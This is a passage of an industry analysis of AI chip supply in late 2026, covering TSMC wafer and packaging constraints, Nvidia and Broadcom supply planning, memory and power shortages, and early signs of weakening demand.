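Rubin systems made up less than a fifth of Nvidia's data center sales that quarter. Most of the rest probably came from Blackwell, so Nvidia needed TSMC to add N3 capacity without taking too much from N5.

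Nvidia's purchase commitments also had to grow. At the new rate of sales and the same gross margin, the $145 billion of supply it reported in May would last five quarters instead of seven.

Broadcom had arranged its supply for 2027 by June, before TSMC warned that supply would be tighter that year. That protects Broadcom's planned sales, but if Google, Anthropic or OpenAI wants more chips in 2027 than Broadcom has planned for, Broadcom will have to compete for the extra wafers.

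### The tightest limit

TSMC's advanced wafers were probably the industry's biggest constraint in late 2026, with packaging close behind. In April, Hariharan said TSMC's customers all named wafers as their biggest constraint. In October, TSMC said demand exceeded supply even after accounting for customers' finances, data center construction and electricity. Wei acknowledged that packaging could still be the biggest constraint for a customer with enough wafers.

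These statements come mostly from TSMC, which benefits when investors believe demand is strong. But its sales support them, and being the bottleneck is also embarrassing for a supplier. Wei told reporters in June, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

Memory was also scarce, but memory makers had raised prices steeply, so a rich buyer could often get more by paying more. In July Wei said he was jealous of a memory company's gross margin of 86 percent, compared with TSMC's 67.7 percent. Paying more did not always get a buyer more of TSMC's wafers, which made wafers the harder limit for a company like Nvidia. However, the high margin applies to memory in general and does not show how much HBM was available.

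Views on whether electricity would limit AI changed during the year. In June, Wei named power and semiconductor capacity as AI's main bottlenecks, according to DIGITIMES's *台積電魏哲家打包票「不亂漲價」 AI瓶頸首重電力與半導體產能* (2026). By October, TSMC had sent its own team to check construction and power at US data centers. Wei said the results were good and the large cloud companies were well prepared. Newer developers may still have to wait for power.

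Shortages of smaller parts can also delay a data center. Wei said in July that chip testers and power management chips were in short supply. TSMC makes the power management chips on much older processes, such as 90 nanometers. In October Laura Chen of Citigroup said that lasers for network equipment were also short. TSMC saw no obstacle to its own expansion in July, but in October it described the supply of manufacturing equipment as tight. A shortage of these machines would mainly affect output in 2027 and later.

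### Signs of weaker demand

Demand for cheaper consumer electronics was already weak. In October Wei said that rising component prices and economic uncertainty were still hurting these markets, so TSMC was planning cautiously for 2027. TSMC's smartphone revenue rose 10 percent from the second quarter to the third, but part of the increase was probably seasonal.

Investors had also begun to doubt AI spending. 박 reports that Asian chip shares fell sharply on 15 October, the day of TSMC's call, amid calls to slow AI development and doubts about whether AI companies could pay for their data centers. Fear of higher US interest rates added to the losses. TSMC replied that it had seen no sign of slowing demand.

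The worries continued into November. On 23 November, Taiwan's premier held a meeting to maintain confidence in the economy. Cliff Hou, speaking as both TSMC's senior vice president and chairman of Taiwan's semiconductor industry association, said that short-term swings would not change the chip industry's growth. The headline of DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) described advanced capacity as still short.

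TSMC's own figures suggested that orders remained strong, and falling share prices are only weak evidence of falling orders. TSMC expected fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion, about 14 percent more than in the third quarter. Its inventory fell from 87 days to 82 because it was shipping more wafers.

However, a fall in orders might not show up in such figures for some time. If the shortage was as large as Bajarin estimated in January, demand could drop by 20 to 25 percent before any line stood idle. TSMC would first see customers accept smaller allocations or stop asking for earlier delivery, while outsiders would see full fabs and rising sales for several more months.
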